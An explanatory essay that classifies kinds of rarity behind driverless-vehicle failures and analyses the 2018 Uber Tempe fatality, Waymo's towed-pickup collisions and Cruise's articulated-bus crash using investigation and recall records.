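# Kinds of rarity in documented driverless vehicle failures

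## Four kinds of rare situation, and where a driving system can fail

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is on. In several American cities, these systems carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, leads the field. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on those streets, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

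Driverless cars handle most situations on the road. When one fails, the usual explanation is that it met something rare. That could be a type of object the engineers never thought of, two everyday objects in a strange arrangement, or a police officer whose hand signals contradict a green light. It could also be the aftermath of a collision, when the ordinary rules of driving give little guidance. These situations can cause different parts of the system to fail, so this section describes the parts first.

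### From sensing to steering

Suppose a car is traveling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 meters per second) and is 40 meters from a crosswalk. A woman on the sidewalk is walking toward the street.

The car first has to sense her. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai describes what each type of sensor supplies. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colors of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map of the street, so the computer can focus its processing on whatever is new or moving.

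The system then classifies the detected object, giving it a label such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown. The label determines which movements the system treats as plausible, since a pedestrian can turn around in one step but a truck can't.

The system also keeps a tracking history, which records where the object has been. If the woman was 0.7 meters further back half a second ago, she is walking at 1.4 meters per second. Path prediction estimates where she will go next. If she is two meters from the car's lane, which is 3.5 meters wide, and keeps walking, she enters it after 1.4 seconds and leaves it after 3.9 seconds. The car reaches the crosswalk after 3.0 seconds, while she is still in the lane. But she might stop at the curb, so the system has to allow for more than one outcome.

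The planner chooses the car's own path and speed, weighing goals against hazards. Here it should brake. Stopping within 40 meters takes a deceleration of 2.2 meters per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. If the correct prediction arrives one second late, the required deceleration rises to 3.4, and if it arrives two seconds late, to 6.8, which is emergency braking. An early mistake therefore does harm even when the system corrects it, because the car has less distance left to stop. If the correction never comes, the planner may choose a path that would be sensible only if its picture of the scene were correct.

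Not every ADS runs these steps as separate programs. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes end-to-end models, which turn sensor data into driving actions in a single program. Waymo has moved from many specialized modules to a few large models, but it keeps a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. For a given failure, it still makes sense to ask whether the car detected the object, labeled it correctly, predicted its movement and chose well, but this is harder to find out with large models.

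### Three meanings of "rare"

Most people use "rare" to mean that a situation seldom comes up per mile. A person who drives 14,000 miles a year would meet an event that happens once in 10 million miles about once in 700 years, so nobody learns to handle it from experience. Waymo's fleet would meet the same event about every two and a half weeks at its recent pace of 3.8 million miles a week. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 and, in its next update, more than 270 million through June, an increase of about 50 million miles in 13 weeks.

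Smaller fleets are in between. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, relays a claim Tesla made in December 2026 but doesn't specify whether the total includes miles under human supervision. If the miles are comparable, Tesla's service should have met the event about once so far. If such events occur at random, there is a 37% chance (1/e) that it has not met one. Averages per mile also hide differences between places. A fleet in Phoenix will hardly ever encounter snow, however far it drives.

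"Rare" can also mean seldom present in the training data, even if the situation is common on the road. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system whose training data contains lane changes and turns but no car joining a freeway, which millions of people do every day. Conversely, a situation that cars almost never meet on the road can be plentiful in training. Waymo, for example, uses simulation to practice events such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes.

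Finally, the designers may have left a situation out, knowingly or by oversight. The system then has no label for the object, no rule for the situation, or no instruction for what comes next. Another of Breitenstein and colleagues' examples fits here, though they use it for something else. A car drives from continental Europe through the Channel Tunnel to Britain, where everyone keeps to the left. Left-hand traffic isn't rare per mile in Britain, but a system built to assume right-hand traffic would be wrong on every road there until somebody changed the assumption.

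People confuse these meanings. "It was a one-in-a-million event" is a claim about how rarely the event occurs per mile driven. We can't infer from it whether the company had trained or designed for the event, or which failures more data would fix.

### The four kinds and their tests

The documented failures sort into four kinds, each with a test question.

A **novel object** is a thing or surface of a type that neither the training nor the design covered. The test is whether the car would have gone wrong if it had met this thing alone on an otherwise ordinary street. A bear on a residential road, one of Breitenstein and colleagues' examples, would qualify for most systems.

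An **unusual configuration** consists of familiar objects in an arrangement the system did not expect, such as a truck being towed backwards. If the system handles each object correctly in its usual place and position but failed anyway, the arrangement was the problem. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and both pedestrians and bicycles are very familiar objects.

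**Rule ambiguity** means that the right action is unclear because a rule needs interpretation or two rules conflict. The test is whether the right action would still be unclear if the system had a perfect list of every object and its movements. A human driver may find the answer obvious, but finding it still requires interpreting the rule. Some companies use remote assistance in these situations, with people at a distance answering the car's questions or giving it guidance.

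**Post-crash behavior** is what the vehicle does from first contact onward. A failure belongs in this category if the car made a harmful choice after that contact. Designers give an ADS a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue the trip. After a crash, though, moving to a better stopping place may be the most dangerous thing the car can do.

Novel object, unusual configuration and rule ambiguity are defined by what was unusual about the situation, while post-crash behavior is defined by when the failure happened. One case can therefore belong to two kinds. The Cruise robotaxi that moved after a crash in San Francisco in 2023 may be an example, because the collision and the movement afterwards can have different causes.

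Outsiders rarely know what a system can handle on a normal day, so the results of these tests often depend on what the company told a regulator. Some cases are also borderline. For example, a bus with a joint in the middle could reasonably be classed as a new type of object or as a familiar one in an odd shape.

Huang and colleagues, who built a dataset of difficult driving scenes, also required an unusual element to force a meaningful change in what the car did, such as braking or changing lanes. A man in a dinosaur costume on the sidewalk is rare, but he would not qualify, because the car can drive past him as it would anyone else.

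### How researchers have sorted rare situations

Engineers call these situations corner cases. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bolte, Bär and colleagues defined one as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". In 2020 Breitenstein and colleagues proposed five levels of corner case, ordered by how hard each should be for a camera-based system to detect. Their 2021 paper added a long list of examples, some of which appear here with the closest of the four kinds.

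| Level | Examples from Breitenstein and colleagues | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead camera pixels; a low sun that blinds the camera | None (a sensing problem) |
| Domain | Heavy snow; left-hand traffic | None (the whole setting changes) |
| Object | A bear on the road; a person with a wheeled walker | Novel object |
| Scene | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration that fills the street | Unusual configuration |
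| Scenario | A person who steps out from behind a parked trailer | None (a known danger, or one that develops over time) |

Rule ambiguity and post-crash behavior have no row of their own because the scheme covers what a camera can recognize, while these two kinds concern what the car should do. For example, Breitenstein and colleagues include a construction site with many extra signs at a crossroads among their scene-level examples because the number of signs is unusual. For a planner, the problem would be deciding which sign to obey.

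Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to lidar and radar in 2021. That year researchers from both groups published a joint paper, *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues), on how to describe corner cases in a way that developers of machine-learning models can use.

All of this work starts from examples, and Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to that. The older lists count a traffic jam as an anomaly, they point out, although the hands-off systems that BMW and Daimler sell work only in traffic jams. Their alternative ignores how odd a scene seems to people and asks whether the training data covers it. In simplified notation, a sensor reading x with correct label y is a corner case if

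P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two types. In a *semantic* corner case an unfamiliar thing appears in an otherwise familiar picture, so the label itself has a probability near zero. In a *co-variate* corner case the things are familiar but the whole picture looks different, as it does in fog.

This definition is a precise version of the "seldom in training data" meaning of rare. Schmidt and colleagues note that, under it, a situation stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training set. The car may still handle that situation badly. They also acknowledge that the definition leaves out some dangers because the image lacks the needed information. For example, a driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might run out, even though no single image shows the child.

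Their experiments suggest that rarity in the data and harm are also different, though related. They trained networks on street scenes in clear weather and then added artificial fog of three densities. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their detector scored 68 at telling lightly fogged images from clear ones, and 98.5 in the densest fog. One network's score for labeling the parts of the scene was 75.8 in the light fog and 68.5 in the dense fog. The fog that was harder to detect also did less damage. These were research networks, and fog is a change of setting rather than a strange object, so the finding may not carry over to a truck facing the wrong way.

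The definition is also impractical for crash cases, because the training data is private and nobody outside the company can look up P. Sorting cases by what was in the scene is cruder, but anyone with the investigation report can do it.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExceptionDrive* that a list of objects is not enough to judge whether a planner is safe, because a planner may need to stop for a vehicle that blocks its lane but yield to the same vehicle in an intersection. They edited hazards into real street images and sorted 21 tasks into six families, one of which, "Signal and Rule Conflict", is close to rule ambiguity. The seven research planners they tested, none of them a commercial robotaxi system, drove into the hazard area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. Rule conflicts made up only 3.6% of the benchmark because few recorded scenes had the right layout and signals. The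 planners did about as badly on the other families.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use a language model to infer the cause of each failure from recordings, then group the causes without setting categories in advance. Grouping failures this way could help show what to fix. In their test on real recordings of kitchen robots, the inferred cause matched the expert's in only 57% of cases, as judged by another language model. Guessing causes from video is still a poor substitute for an investigation that has the vehicle's own logs.

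### What counts as a documented failure

The cases come from vehicles built to drive themselves. They include Uber's car in Tempe, whose software was meant to do the driving while a test operator was aboard to step in if needed. Driver-assistance systems don't qualify because the person is the driver throughout, so a crash depends partly on human attention.

The evidence comes from crash investigations, regulators' orders and recall reports. Investigations are the best source for classifying a case because they can set out what the system perceived moment by moment. Orders show what regulators considered serious enough to stop. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* describes a November 2026 order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Waymo's driverless freeway trips as "an imminent hazard to public safety".

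A recall report, also called a Part 573 report, is a company's filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describing a defect, its history and the remedy. The company writes the report, so the description of the defect is its own account. Recalled cars may never go back to a workshop. Days after the California order, Waymo filed two reports on one day, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. For one defect, Waymo had already sent every car new software over the air. For the other, it had no final fix yet and kept the cars off freeways.

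NHTSA can also open a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall's remedy worked. The agency tends to open one when the same kind of incident keeps happening after the fix, so a query is often the first official sign that a failure has come back.

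## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. She was most of the way across when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The SUV was a test car for the automated driving system (ADS) that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. The ADS was driving, with a test operator behind the wheel.

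The most detailed account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Uber gave it the car's recorded data, so investigators could reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg and what path it predicted for her at each moment.

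The SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, and the automated driving system had been driving for about 19 minutes. The SUV had a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor failures during the trip. The software labeled anything it couldn't identify as "other".

### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was in the right-hand of two through lanes, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. This is the NTSB's timeline, slightly condensed.

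| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Flips between vehicle and other | Flips between the left lane and standing still |
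| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None | None; the operator steers and the ADS switches off |

Radar detected Herzberg first, when she was about 350 feet (107 meters) ahead of the SUV and 10 feet out from the median curb. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software treated the lidar detection as a new object, so it had no earlier positions from which to calculate a speed and assumed the object was standing still.

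At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed to vehicle and the software restarted its tracking of Herzberg. By 3.9 seconds it had recorded a few positions. Because vehicles normally drive along their lane, it predicted that she would travel up the left lane, alongside the SUV. For the next second or so, the label kept changing, and the prediction alternated between that path and no movement. Both predictions were wrong, and both left the SUV's path clear.

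The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, at first a stationary one and then one riding up the left lane. It kept that second prediction for one second, while she walked across the left lane toward the SUV's lane. The SUV slowed by less than 1 mph in that time, and only because its route had a right turn coming up.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed the label back to "other", and for the first time the object was partly in the SUV's lane. The planner set a path around it on the right, which would have suited a stationary object, but Herzberg was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, the software had again classified her as a bicycle, now directly ahead, and there was no longer room to go around her. The software detected an emergency and withheld braking for one second, then sounded an alarm in the cabin and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator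 turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the ADS off, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The SUV carried Herzberg 75 feet up the road. A person was controlling it by then, whereas the automated driving system was still driving after the impact in the Cruise crash of 2023.

### Why the changing labels mattered

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software predicted each object's path by combining its tracking history with a goal based on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane got the goal of following that lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal. The software treated its current position as permanent and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.

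When the system changed its label for the woman, it discarded her tracking history. In *What's my role?*, a paper on responsibility for AI systems that can endanger people, Ryan et al. (2024) attribute the missing collision warning to this loss.

A rough calculation suggests how useful the history was. The road was 51 feet wide, with two 13.6-foot through lanes and a 4-foot bicycle lane on the right. Herzberg was 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB places her just entering the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. She had moved nearly 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 5.8 feet (1.8 meters) per second. At that pace, she would enter the SUV's lane 2.4 seconds later, about 1.5 seconds before the crash, which is when the log first shows her partly in that lane.

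So even without identifying her, software that tracked her past positions and extended her path in a straight line could have predicted the collision 3.9 seconds before impact, when the SUV was 243 feet (74 meters) away. Stopping in that distance requires braking at a steady 2.7 meters per second squared, which is an ordinary rate.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019) that losing the object's tracking history was a worse error than mislabeling it. He wrote that these systems routinely mislabel objects, and that this is supposed to matter less because they track the objects anyway.

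I think he is mostly right, but one stretch of the log complicates the argument.

The system classified Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, while she moved nearly two meters sideways. It was again building a history of her movement, but it still predicted that she would stay in the left lane. The lane-following goal seems to have outweighed about a second of evidence that she was crossing the lane. This is an inference, because the NTSB cautions that the prediction used more factors than its timeline lists. If it is correct, keeping the history would have helped less than Templeton supposed, unless Uber had also loosened its assumptions about where bicycles go.

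The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, although it could identify pedestrians anywhere, according to the analysis in the NTSB's final report. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* wrongly says that the system couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The mistake is understandable, because an earlier passage of the final report gives the missing crosswalk as the reason she wasn't labeled one. The system did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it had labeled them pedestrians continuously and measured their speed.

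The NTSB lists this gap as one of three reasons for the wrong prediction, along with the wrong labels and the lost history. Templeton and Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on the safety of self-driving cars, disagree. Koopman's *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* (2019) points out that a rule about pedestrians can't have affected someone the software never classified as a pedestrian. That is correct for this crash, but if "pedestrian" had been one of the labels the software switched between, it would have had no history for her and given her no crossing goal, and its prediction would have been just as bad.

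### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed, a rate engineers call jerk. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, a delay known as action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

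Uber told investigators that it added the delay because of false alarms. A system under development sometimes detects hazards that don't exist, and an SUV that brakes hard for no reason at 45 mph endangers the people behind it. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash, although the NTSB doesn't connect those collisions to false alarms.

After that second, if the permitted braking could still prevent the crash, the software used it. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It never braked hard just to make a crash less severe. But a situation counted as an emergency only if preventing a crash required more than the permitted braking, and a second later it would normally require even more. The software could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased during that second.

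The arithmetic shows how late 1.2 seconds was. At 44 mph the SUV covers 19.7 meters per second. The distance needed to stop is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration, so braking at 7 takes

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 meters,

which the SUV covers in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. That assumes full braking from the first instant. With the jerk limit, the brakes need 7/5 = 1.4 seconds just to reach full strength. The SUV travels 25 meters in that time and slows only to 14.8 meters per second, and it needs another 16 meters to stop. The total is 41 meters, or 2.1 seconds of travel. Going by the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the software recognized the emergency.

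To stop in time within its own limits, the ADS therefore had to start braking by about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point it had classified her as a bicycle in the next lane.

Braking could still have reduced the impact speed. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* quotes Dr. Humphreys, who estimated from the NTSB's preliminary findings that 1.3 seconds of braking would have cut the speed from 43 to 24 mph. That would have required braking at about 6.5 meters per second squared from the start, which the jerk limit ruled out. Under that limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the SUV only to about 35 mph over the remaining 22 meters. The delay was a bad choice, but removing it alone would have reduced the impact speed only a little.

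The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving because its radar shared frequencies with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the SUV missed her in 17 of the 20 because slowing down gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and its system was rated for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, about the speed the SUV was doing. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, got a similar result on a test track, where the Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot.

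The design relied on the operator to catch whatever the software missed, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber's poor safety culture for several contributing factors. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the cabin videos that would have caught her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Koopman argues that focusing on the software's faults is therefore the wrong lesson to draw, since test cars exist to reveal faults and the company's job is to keep an alert person in the seat. That is a fair account of how this death should have been prevented, but the software's faults are what matters in a driverless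 car, because nobody is in the seat to catch them.

### How rare was the scene?

At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted people on about 500 feet of North Mill Avenue for 24 hours in June 2018. It recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on a road that carried 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. A musical event took place at a nearby business during the count, so the NTSB thinks the usual number is smaller, possibly much smaller. (Templeton wrote that a concert had made crossings more common on the night of the crash, but the NTSB mentions an event only on the day of the count.) The count covered only one Tuesday, and the report doesn't give the number of people who crossed the road or the number who came after dark.

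Even rare crossings add up for a fleet, though. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If only one person a day walked across the northbound lanes there, taking ten seconds, a car arriving at a random moment would find somebody in the road once in 8,640 passes, or about six times in 50,000. With ten people a day, it would be nearly 60 times. This estimate is rough because test cars don't arrive at random moments, but it also leaves out all but one short stretch of the 11-mile route.

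Uber's staff knew that people crossed there and elsewhere. The NTSB wrote in the factual part of its report that operators "routinely encountered" jaywalkers while the automated driving system was driving, but used the word "occasionally" in its analysis. Uber trained operators for these encounters on a closed course with motorized dummies.

The Tempe crash, at 10 p.m. on North Mill Avenue, fits one of the most common patterns in US pedestrian deaths. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Safety* (2018) reports that nearly 6,000 pedestrians were killed on US roads in 2016. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) found that nearly all of the increase in pedestrian deaths from 2009 to 2018 happened in darkness, mostly on urban arterials (major through streets).

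Two things about the scene were less common. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, and nobody seems to have counted how often people push one across a road at night. She also didn't react, looking toward the SUV only about a second before it hit her. The NTSB thinks the methamphetamine in her blood may have affected her perception and judgment. Templeton calls her failure to react bad luck for Uber, since most people who cross a fast road check for headlights and wait. If he is right, the jaywalkers that Uber's cars encountered every week were mostly protecting themselves, and a car that couldn't predict their movements would usually not hit them.

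### What more examples could have fixed

A woman pushing a bicycle is an unusual configuration by the test in the previous section. The software had a label and a goal for a pedestrian at a crosswalk and for a cyclist riding along a lane, but a person walking a bicycle across the road between intersections matched neither. Robotaxis later made related mistakes with a towed truck and a jointed bus.

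A classifier trained on thousands of examples of people pushing bicycles, seen from the side and at night, would probably have settled on "pedestrian" sooner and kept that label. The software could then have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, even without a crossing goal.

Templeton notes that at long range a person with a bicycle is just a diffuse blob of lidar points, and he expected the cameras to do better. But in the recording from the ADS's own forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible, shoes first, only about two seconds before impact. By then it was nearly too late to stop within the software's limits. The NTSB found that a person at the site could see much better than the video suggests, so the cameras may have been a weak point that extra training examples would not have fixed.

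The other faults were decisions that people at Uber made. Engineers chose to discard an object's history when its label changed, to treat unidentified objects as stationary, to give pedestrians no crossing goal away from crosswalks, and to hold back hard braking for a second. Uber also chose to run without Volvo's emergency brakes. Training the classifier to recognize people pushing bicycles would have left all of these choices in place, and they could have caused trouble with the next object the software couldn't classify consistently. The NTSB similarly notes that identifying objects is hard for any ADS, so a developer should expect errors and build in protection against them.

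### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

To address the design faults, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow it to predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber shortened the action suppression delay, then removed it, and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed. At that rate the brakes reach full strength in 0.35 seconds, and the stopping distance from 44 mph falls from about 41 meters to 31. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed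 with Volvo on which system's command should take priority.

In a letter to Congress, Uber (2020) added that it had reduced delays in the software and improved its detection and tracking of pedestrians and cyclists. It had also put a second operator back in the car, with a camera that detects distraction.

The NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that it classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. The figures are plausible, since stopping within 88 meters requires a deceleration of only about 2.3 meters per second squared.

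However, this was Uber's own test, on a crash it had spent six months studying. The September version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference. Because the new software got the label right early, the replay is weak evidence of how well it would cope if the label kept changing, which was the original problem.

There is also no good evidence on false alarms, which were the reason for action suppression. Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for nonexistent hazards had not increased, but that was at 25 mph or less. It was still testing at those speeds on the Pittsburgh loop at the end of August 2019, so we can't tell from its record up to then whether the failure would have come back on a 45 mph road at night.

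## A towed truck and a jointed bus, 2023

Uber's test car had an operator who could have stopped it. By 2023, Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, were running cars with nobody at the wheel. That year their cars hit a pickup truck and a bus, both ordinary vehicles on a city street. Nobody was hurt, but both companies filed recall reports, and both blamed errors in predicting the other vehicle's path.

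### A pickup that faced one way and moved another

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the shared center lane for left turns, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Report 30270-7013* (2024), a crash report to NHTSA, a Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, heading south at 35 mph in clear weather, and its front left corner hit the pickup at 10:25 a.m. Pacific time.

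The tow truck kept going. Two minutes later, according to the times in Waymo's *Report 30270-6878* (2023), a second Waymo car hit the same pickup with the same corner. The second car was heading east at 23 mph, so the tow truck had changed streets. Neither Waymo car had passengers.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo described the arrangement its software couldn't handle. The towed vehicle's rearmost axle "had a significant steer angle applied". On a pickup towed backwards, the rearmost axle is the front one, so the front wheels were turned to one side.

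The geometry is simple. The tow truck lifts the pickup's back wheels, and the front wheels roll along behind. Wheels roll in the direction they point, so on a straight road the pickup settles at whatever angle lines its front wheels up with the road. If the steering is turned 20 degrees, the body sits 20 degrees askew. With 3.7 meters between the axles, the trailing end is then

3.7 × sin 20° ≈ 1.3 meters

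to one side of the tow truck's path, which is enough to put it about half a meter over the lane line. It stays there for as long as the tow truck drives straight. (The 20 degrees is an illustration, as Waymo didn't publish the angle.)

Vehicles almost never move like this. One angled 20 degrees to its lane is normally turning or changing lanes, and at 35 mph it would cross a whole lane in about 0.7 seconds. The pickup moved along the road without getting closer to either side. Waymo called this a "persistent orientation mismatch" in its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) and gave it as the reason for the wrong prediction.

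The company didn't say what the wrong prediction was, but the pickup's position suggests two possibilities. Its leading end was in the turn lane and its trailing end was in the Waymo car's lane. The software may have expected the pickup to keep moving along the line of its body, which would have taken it left, out of the Waymo car's lane. Or it may have treated the pickup as a trailer and expected it to swing back into line behind the tow truck, as trailers do after a turn, which would also have cleared the lane.

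The cars probably had time to detect that the pickup wasn't leaving the lane. Waymo describes both contacts as being at low relative speed. A car that closes at 5 mph, for example, takes nine seconds to cover the last 20 meters, long enough for the pickup to have left the lane if it was about to.

### A bus with its front out of view

The Cruise collision happened nine months earlier, on March 23, in San Francisco. An articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop ahead of a driverless Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car at first detected both sections, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. Shortly afterwards the bus began to slow.

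Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the software recognized that the bus could bend and predicted the movement of its two sections together, with the rear following the predicted path of the front. Once the front was out of view, the software had no new measurements of it and assumed that it was still moving forward. It then assumed the same of the rear, even though the rear was in plain view and slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

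The joint lets the two sections point in different directions but keeps them connected, so if the rear slows, the front must be slowing too. The measured speed of the rear was therefore good evidence about the hidden front, but the software instead used a guess about the front to estimate the rear's motion.

A short delay in braking would have been enough to cause this crash. If the bus had stopped and the car was braking at 5 meters per second squared when it hit at 10 mph (4.5 meters per second), the car needed another 4.5² / (2 × 5) ≈ 2 meters to stop. A car doing 20 mph covers that distance in less than a quarter of a second. Cruise published neither the braking rate nor the approach speed, so this is only a rough illustration.

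Cruise thought the error required an unlucky combination of events. The car had to see both sections of the bus and then only the rear, and the bus had to brake close to the car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view. Cruise's cars met buses like this one every day without hitting them. Driverless cars seldom run into the back of anything. In NHTSA's count of rear-end crashes involving automated cars with no safety driver, the automated car was hit from behind in 256 and hit the vehicle ahead in 6.

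Cruise also cited its record of more than a million driverless miles with no other collision of this type. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty part of the software arrived in an update on January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Miles driven before then can't be used to estimate how often the fault would cause a collision, though they do suggest that Cruise's cars had coped with jointed buses until the update made them worse at it.

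### What the two predictions had in common

Both cases are unusual configurations, and this includes the bus because Cruise's software had recognized that it could bend. The problem was the arrangement and the timing.

The Phoenix software may have assumed that a vehicle is one rigid body that moves the way it faces, if it really did extend the pickup's path along its body. The software in the bus case didn't make that assumption, but used a more sophisticated model and failed because of it.

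In both cases, the software's prediction, based on how that kind of vehicle normally moves, seems to have outweighed the measured movement of the part directly in the car's way. The Tempe crash was similar in part, since Uber's software kept predicting that a "bicycle" would follow its lane while Herzberg walked across it.

Ignoring expectations and extending the measured movement in a straight line would have worked for the pickup, but it would make a car worse at ordinary driving. A vehicle's angle often reveals a turn before the vehicle has moved noticeably sideways, so a driver who waited for the sideways movement would brake late every time someone cut in. The software therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and a way to notice when they have disagreed for too long. A lane change takes only a few seconds, so a truck that is still at an angle after that and hasn't changed lanes is doing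 something else.

The bus case is harder because the whole episode lasted only a few seconds. The useful principle there is that a guess about something hidden shouldn't override a measurement of something visible.

### Why the same truck got hit twice

The two cars that hit the same pickup within two minutes shared a software defect. Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles and listed 100% of them as having it. Identical software tends to make the same mistake in the same scene, which engineers call correlated failure. If the cars' mistakes had been independent, two collisions with one pickup so close together would have been very unlikely.

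In a simplified example, ten human drivers pass an odd scene, and each has an independent 10% chance of hitting something. On average there is one collision, and the chance that all ten crash is one in ten billion. Now suppose ten cars with identical software pass the scene, and there is a 10% chance that the software gets it wrong. The average is still one collision, but there is a 10% chance that all ten cars crash and a 90% chance that none does. The variance in the number of crashes is ten times as large (9 instead of 0.9).

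Human errors are sometimes linked, since an unlit trailer at night can fool one driver after another. Identical cars also don't always fail together, because they arrive at different speeds and see things from different positions. Cruise ran extensive simulations and found that a repeat of the bus crash was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, so the next Cruise car behind the same bus would probably have been fine.

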